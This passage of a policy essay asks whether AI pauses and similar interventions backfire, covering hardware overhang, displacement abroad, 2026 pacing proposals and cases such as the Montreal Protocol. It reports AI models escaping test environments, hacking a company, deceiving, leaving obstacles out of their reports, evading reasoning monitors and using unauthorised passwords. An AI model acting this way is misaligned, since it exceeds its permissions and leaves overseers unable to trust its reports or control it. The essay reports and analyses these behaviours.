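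Others in the debate disputed this history, arguing that some early theory had anticipated later research. They also doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour meant much, because a more capable model might behave well only while people had power over it. Some proposed starting a pause just before AI became dangerous, so that researchers would have the most advanced safe models to work on.

Events have overtaken three of Belrose's premises:

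- GPT-4 is no longer the limit. A pause that began now would leave researchers with far more capable models, including ones that work for long periods by themselves. They would have plenty to study, so this objection is much weaker than it was in 2023.
- It is harder to believe that alignment is going well. An internal OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, as Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, recounts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments to reach the internet without their developers' permission. These incidents don't prove that the models had hidden hostile goals, but they do show that developers cannot reliably control them.
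- Gradual progress is no longer a safe assumption. Belrose expected AI to improve steadily unless a pause interrupted it. By 2026 the leading companies believed that they might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster.

The last change matters most because it alters the baseline in Belrose's argument, which compared a sudden jump after a pause with steady progress without one. If AI is about to accelerate sharply anyway, a pause may postpone a jump instead of creating one.

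The hacking incident also supports part of her argument, because researchers learned about this failure from a highly capable model and might never have seen it in a weaker one.

### Whether the work would move abroad

Belrose expected that if only some countries paused, secret labs would rent computers in the countries that hadn't, the least careful researchers would move to those countries, and their governments would invest heavily while they had the chance. Supporters of a pause replied that the pausing countries could refuse to export advanced chips. That reply looks stronger now that American export controls have probably left China short of computing power.

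An American pause would stop Anthropic, but it would also stop xAI, which received one of the Future of Life Institute's failing grades. Work would not necessarily move from careful labs to careless ones.

A country that paused for longer than its lead would fall behind. Suppose American labs were eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese labs did not speed up during a pause. After a six-month pause, the American labs would still be two months ahead, but after a year they would be four months behind. Some participants in the 2023 debate therefore wanted a leading country to pause for nearly as long as its lead, but no longer. This is sensible in theory, but nobody knows exactly how long the lead is or when AI will become dangerous.

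Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. His group would still have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing. This plan avoids the worst displacement only if the government can tell, before the lead runs out, that the talks have failed.

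### The hardware overhang

Belrose's third objection is that chips would keep improving during a pause. She called the result a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that builds up while labs cannot use it for training and becomes available all at once when the pause ends. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of *t* years, it would have grown by a factor of

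*2^(t ÷ 2.5)*

Ten years contain four doublings, or a factor of 16. The same formula gives very different results for the much shorter delays proposed in 2026.

| Length of pause | Computing power per dollar afterwards |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.01 times as much |
| 60 days | 1.05 times |
| 90 days | 1.07 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 10 years | 16 times |
| 20 years | 256 times |

A delay of 60 to 90 days would therefore add only 5% to 7%. The true overhang could be larger, because companies would also buy more chips and find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose a lab's total computing power doubles every year, and every nine months better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result, which is an older estimate for image recognition. After 60 to 90 days, the lab could do the equivalent of 30% to 50% more training than before, which is a noticeable increase but far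 less than a factor of 16.

A pause would not necessarily backfire even if it left labs with a large overhang of unused chips. The chips would have existed without the pause, and labs would have used them sooner. When the pause ends, a lab can at most catch up with where it would have been. The pause could still do harm if the lab catches up all at once, without the intermediate models in which researchers could have found and fixed problems.

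Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the limit in steps. After a ten-year pause, for example, they might let labs double the computing power they use for training every six months. Since chips would still be improving, labs would take about two and a half years to use up the overhang. Belrose accepted that a gradual end would help but doubted that governments would manage one, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and voters would be arguing about when to end it. Her objection is therefore much stronger against a long national pause than against a delay of a few months.

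### A verified international pause

If every country with many advanced chips joined a pause, and inspectors could verify compliance, AI development would have almost nowhere else to move. Belrose thought such an agreement very unlikely, since any country that stayed out or cheated could gain enormous economic and military advantages. But this is mainly an argument that campaigners would fail, not that they would make things worse. A government can negotiate a treaty and refuse to sign until enough others do. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, pointed to partial successes such as the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

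Matthew Barnett, who also took part, worried about what would happen if a pause succeeded. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI enough to delay its spread by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s, but others become permanent. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after Fukushima was supposed to last three months. Governments suspended above-ground nuclear tests in 1958 and turned the suspension into a treaty in 1963.

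Barnett gave two reasons why an AI pause might last. If governments let labs resume only after proving that their models are safe, the labs may never manage it, because a deceptive model could appear safe even under close inspection. The overhang would also grow every year, which would make ending the pause more frightening.

He then argued that a long pause would require an oppressive world government. In 2023 he estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and that this much computing cost roughly $1 million. Even if governments made chips eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their old level in about seven to ten years if they halved every two to three years. Governments would then have to watch almost everyone with a computer and stop researchers from sharing ideas for more efficient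 training.

The usual reply is that governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted a global police state. Most treaties fail because countries refuse to sign or do not comply, and none has yet produced a world tyranny. This reply seems right but addresses only part of Barnett's argument. Ordinary regulation can hold back a technology for decades without a police state, as it has with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making a pause expire unless they vote to renew it, though they might keep renewing it out of fear.

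A permanent pause would not have backfired if its sponsors only wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it would have achieved that aim. But it would also have caused terrible losses, including any cures that AI would have helped to find. Barnett was much less certain about a brief pause and did not claim that it would do harm.

### The proposals of 2026

The debate has since moved from stopping AI to slowing it. According to Fortune (2026), the AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one interpretation in which pausing means stepping on the brakes, and pacing means not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can switch off.

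The letter avoids most of the objections to a pause because it would not restrict anyone immediately. It also asks for the means to verify a pause, which addresses the complaint that verification is impossible. Soares thought the letter understated the danger. By one rough count, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, but they included many senior people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

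In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Instead of a pause, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside labs. The laws would also let the government block dangerous models. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

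Labs could still train models during this period, so the hardware overhang would be even smaller than the table implies. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of this length, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If the American lead is only a few months, delays of that size might use up much of it, but probably not all.

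Anthropic's plan to pace AI development is more likely to do too little than to backfire. The company has started with a wait of just 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds almost laughably short. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level. One 14-day wait per generation would add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can use older models while they wait.

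David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to a December report by Axios. He meant that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He has a point, because a rich company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But the waiting period would hurt the lab with the best model most, because it loses the most by not using its model. Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, the plan would backfire on safety only if it weakened the rules overall, for instance by giving Congress an excuse to override stricter state laws.

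The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to what Belrose and Barnett feared. The bill has not become law. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

| Proposal | Would work move abroad? | Would an overhang build up? | Could it become permanent? |
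|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing | Not until governments use them | Not until governments use them | The tools could, without any restriction |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Slightly | Very little | Yes, and regulators could lengthen it |
| American pause followed by talks | Yes, if the talks drag on | Yes, with every month of delay | Less likely, since labs resume if talks fail |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, unless other countries join | Yes, for as long as it lasts | Very likely, because it outlaws some systems outright |

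In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. This would resemble Amodei's speed limit, but with no end date. American labs could keep training models and using their chips, so it would create less of an overhang than a full pause. But foreign labs could still automate their research, and American inspectors would have to work out when ordinary programming help becomes self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips more efficient, so a badly drafted ban could stop routine work or miss dangerous work.

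## How well the three conditions predict backfire

Nobody has tried a worldwide pause on AI, but biologists once paused part of their own field, and that pause did not backfire. The three conditions need testing on cases like this. If successful interventions faced exit options, coalition reactions and irreversibility as often as failed ones, we could not use these conditions to predict backfire.

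### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

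In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do next.

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

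By Berg's later account, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. They had few exit options, because not many laboratories could do the work and most relied on public money. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique, also signed the letter and were giving up experiments of their own, so other biologists could hardly see it as an attack from outside. Biologists did organise against outsiders a few years later, when members of Congress proposed laws on the research, and none of the bills passed.

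The moratorium did not backfire, but it may not have prevented much harm either. Recombinant DNA turned out to be far less dangerous than people had feared, so the deferred experiments would probably have hurt nobody. The delay also did little to hold back the field, since bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. A frontier lab has much more to lose from a pause because it has customers and rivals, whereas in 1974 hardly anyone was selling anything made with recombinant DNA.

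### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a stronger test because it restricted a large international industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but companies could still use CFCs for other purposes and in other countries.

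In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended production almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

Trade limits in the treaty reduced the risk that factories would move to countries that had not joined. Members had to stop buying CFCs from most non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it lost customers each time another country joined. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, apparently in part to protect those exports. So many countries joined that members rarely had to use the trade limits, which worked mostly as a threat. Poorer members also received ten extra years and money to convert their factories.

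American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance in 1980 to resist regulation, but by 1986 the alliance and DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted international limits. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too.

The substitutes were also much less harmful to the ozone layer. By the treaty's measure, a kilogram of HCFC-22, a common early replacement, does 5.5% as much damage to ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11. Even if HCFC-22 had replaced every kilogram of CFC-11 (*s* = 1 in the break-even condition), the damage would have fallen by 94.5%. Later replacements spared the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases, a harm the ozone measure doesn't include, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too.

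Some CFC production and trade did continue illegally. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s, and factories in eastern China made CFC-11 after 2012 until atmospheric measurements exposed them. The illegal amounts were small compared with the total reduction. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That baseline is probably too bleak, because governments would presumably have acted once the damage became obvious, but the treaty clearly made things much better.

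The Montreal Protocol also shows that the design of an intervention can affect whether an exit option exists. Its negotiators expected production to move and wrote the treaty to prevent the move.

### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had no such way to bind its competitors when it held back a model in September 2026. It had already paused its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the new model to be much better at working without human help.

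On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Ray describes a decision not to release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would build later ones on the same base model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

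Customers had plenty of alternatives, and Jackson mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic. But the easiest alternative was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still selling. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Still, OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 Astra more prone to deception than its predecessors, so by the break-even condition, customers who stayed with GPT-6 Astra could not have made the decision backfire.

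OpenAI could also lose some customers without serious harm. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Staff did not visibly revolt either. The company's own management made the decision, so the intervener and the target were the same, and there was no outsider for staff to defend anyone against.

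OpenAI published the safety report for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model. In the meantime, OpenAI released smaller models from the 6.1 series (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

It is much less clear that the wait produced a safer model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the report's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. Mowshowitz judges the model "pretty misaligned" in a later review,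 *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Several facts that would settle the matter are not public:

- How badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, points out that OpenAI's information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.
- Whether OpenAI fixed the cause. The main findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model. Fazl Barez, another of those researchers, warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place.
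- What competitors did. Jackson thought they might use the delay to get ahead, but no public figures show how many customers left or whether any lab hurried a release.
- How OpenAI used the model internally. Holding back a release does not protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing.

The decision was probably slightly better for safety than releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October would have been, but that judgment deserves little confidence. OpenAI could also decide differently next time, which is why Jackson wants governments to make such decisions.

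### The cases compared

The table adds these three cases to the main earlier ones. Irreversibility is how long the intervention's effects last, whether good or bad, and confidence is how certain the verdict on the outcome is. A simple rule is to expect backfire when at least two of the three conditions are strong or high. A dagger marks cases where this rule is wrong.

| Case | Exit option | Coalition reaction | Irreversibility | Abruptness | Outcome against baseline | Confidence |
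|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin's new pill | Strong | Weak | High | High | Worse on overdose deaths by 2017 | Medium |
| German nuclear closures | Strong | Weak | High | High | Worse on deaths from power generation | Medium |
| Altman's removal | Strong | Strong | High | High | Worse on the board's oversight | Medium |
| Infant simulators † | Weak | Weak | High | Low | Worse on teenage pregnancy | High |
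| Goya boycott † | Medium | Strong | Low | High | Worse on sales, for three weeks | Medium |
| *Brown v. Board of Education* † | Medium | Strong | High | Low | Worse politically at first, later better | Medium |
| US chip controls † | Medium | Strong | High | High | Better on computing power, worse on toolmaking | Medium |
| Montreal Protocol | Weak | Weak | High | Low | Much better | High |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Weak | Weak | Low | Medium | About the same | Medium |
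| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Strong | Weak | Medium | High | Better | Medium |
| SB 1047 | Medium | Strong | Low | Low | Probably better | Low |
| GPT-4o's first withdrawal | Weak | Strong | Low | High | Slightly better | Medium |
| Anthropic's refusal | Strong | Medium | Medium | Low | Slightly better | Low |
| QuitGPT | Strong | Weak | Low | Medium | Slightly better or the same | Low |
| AstraZeneca suspensions | Medium | Weak | Medium | High | About the same on vaccination | Medium |
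| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Strong | Weak | Low | High | Probably slightly better | Low |

Five of the 16 interventions backfired, if *Brown* is judged by its later results and the chip controls by computing power. The rule gives the right answer in 12 cases, only one more than always predicting "no backfire" would.

| Condition | Backfires where it was strong or high | Backfires elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
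| Exit option | 3 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Coalition reaction | 2 of 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Irreversibility | 4 of 7 | 1 of 9 |
| Abruptness | 4 of 9 | 1 of 7 |
| At least two of the first three | 3 of 5 | 2 of 11 |

A coalition reaction by itself barely predicts backfire in these cases, and an exit option predicts it slightly better. Seven cases had a strong exit option, and three of them backfired. In those three, the alternative was clearly more harmful than the original, as the break-even condition would predict. In the other four, the alternative was about as safe as the original or safer. This difference may explain why an exit option isn't a better predictor.

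The infant simulators are the hardest case for the theory to explain. The evidence of backfire is strongest there, but neither an exit option nor a coalition reaction accounts for it. The programme itself seems to have had the wrong effect on the girls. Studying competitors or allies would not have revealed that, although a small trial might have.

### Why these numbers prove little

With so few cases, one changed judgment can reverse the result. If the new OxyContin pill is judged by overdose deaths in 2013, when there was no clear change, the rule predicts 11 cases correctly, while always predicting "no backfire" gets 12 right. If Goya's exit option counts as strong, since shops sell other brands of beans, the rule gets 13 right. Even with the current scores, five cases picked at random would include at least three of the five backfires about 14% of the time.

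The cases are also famous ones, so the rate of five backfires in 16 doesn't measure how often interventions backfire in general. Choosing famous cases can also create a false pattern, by a different mechanism from the one that hides successful threats in the sanctions data. Imagine 50 abrupt interventions and 50 gradual ones, with five backfires in each group. If people remember every abrupt intervention but only the gradual ones that backfired, a historian would find a backfire rate of 10% for abrupt interventions and 100% for gradual ones.

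Hindsight also affects the scores, especially those for irreversibility. People tend to judge that an action was irreversible and that it backfired if the damage lasted, and to judge that it was neither if the damage faded quickly. Irreversibility may therefore look like the best predictor partly because its score already reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict.

The conditions also influence each other. An exit option can strengthen a coalition, as Microsoft's job offers did at OpenAI, but so can the lack of one, as with GPT-4o. Treating two strong conditions as separate causes may therefore count the same cause twice.

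In a fairer test, people would score interventions before anyone knows the result. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres would be a good first case. Researchers could publish their scores and predictions now and check them in two years. For older cases, they could give documents from before the intervention to people who do not know the outcome, though this would be hard to arrange for a case as well known as Altman's removal.

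### Hirschman's warning

People also predict backfire for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against the rights proclaimed in the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. He found that opponents of reform made the same three predictions each time: that a reform would worsen the problem it was meant to solve ("perversity"), that it would change nothing ("futility"), and that it would endanger something people already valued ("jeopardy"). These correspond closely to backfire, complete displacement and harm on another measure.

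Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes have perverse effects, but he objected to how readily people assume them. They often do so because the argument is convenient: it lets an opponent publicly endorse the reformer's goal while opposing every step towards it. A company that would lose money from a safety rule has an obvious reason to argue that the rule would backfire.

Some predictions of backfire come true, as with the schools in Perth and the new OxyContin pill. Experts also warned that pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine would wreck the vaccination campaign and that court rulings would turn the public against gay people, but the best evidence supports neither warning. A prediction of backfire deserves attention when its proponent specifies which measurable outcome will get worse and how. It deserves less when the same person also argues that the reform will be futile, because chip controls,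 for example, cannot both leave China's computing power unchanged and increase it.

Hirschman noticed that reformers also have stock arguments, such as the claim that failing to act will bring disaster. Someone planning an intervention should therefore be as suspicious of "we cannot wait" as of "this will backfire".

### Questions to ask before acting

The conditions are more useful as questions than as a formula:

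1. Where will the activity go, and how harmful will it be there?
2. Who will defend the target, and who will defend the decision?
3. What will remain if we reverse the action?
4. What does waiting cost?

Suppose a lab plans to release a model to 1,000 companies on Thursday. On Monday its safety team tells the board that in tests the model sometimes used passwords nobody had given it. The board estimates that the release would cause 20 security incidents in the first month, or 0.02 per company.

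If the board halts the release on Monday without a plan, 600 of the companies switch to a rival whose model causes 0.03 incidents per company, and the other 400 wait. That leads to 18 incidents instead of 20. The chief executive and the sales staff are furious, and nobody has asked the safety team to explain the results to their colleagues. Many of the companies that switch sign one-year contracts, so most will not return even if the fault turns out to be trivial. A modest reaction inside the lab could easily cause more incidents than the two the halt prevents.

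Waiting until Thursday does very little harm, because no customer has the model yet. The main danger before then is inside the lab, so on Monday the board restricts the staff's own use of the model. Over the next three days, the board arranges to offer customers the lab's previous model, which causes 0.005 incidents per company, and asks an outside laboratory to repeat the tests. It also persuades the chief executive to announce a 30-day hold, the reasons for it, and the results that would end it.

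| Question | Halt on Monday | Halt on Thursday, after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the activity go? | 600 companies to a rival, 400 wait | 100 to a rival, 800 to the older model, 100 wait |
| Who will defend the target? | The chief executive and sales staff | Some sales staff |
| What will remain after a reversal? | Lost customers and a divided company | A month's delay and a few lost customers |
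| What does waiting cost? | Nobody has asked | Almost nothing until Thursday |
| Incidents in the first month | 18 | 7 |

The prepared halt leads to three incidents at the rival and four with the older model. It prevents 13 incidents, compared with two for the hasty halt. Preparation might also change the decision, since the outside laboratory might find that the fault was in the test.

If the chief executive could respond by bringing the launch forward, waiting would do much more harm, and the board should order a short freeze on Monday and prepare while it lasts.

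Preparation also limits the harm if the board underestimates how dangerous the rival's model is, which it can only guess. If that model causes 0.04 incidents per company instead of 0.03, the hasty halt leads to 24 incidents and backfires, while the prepared halt leads to eight.
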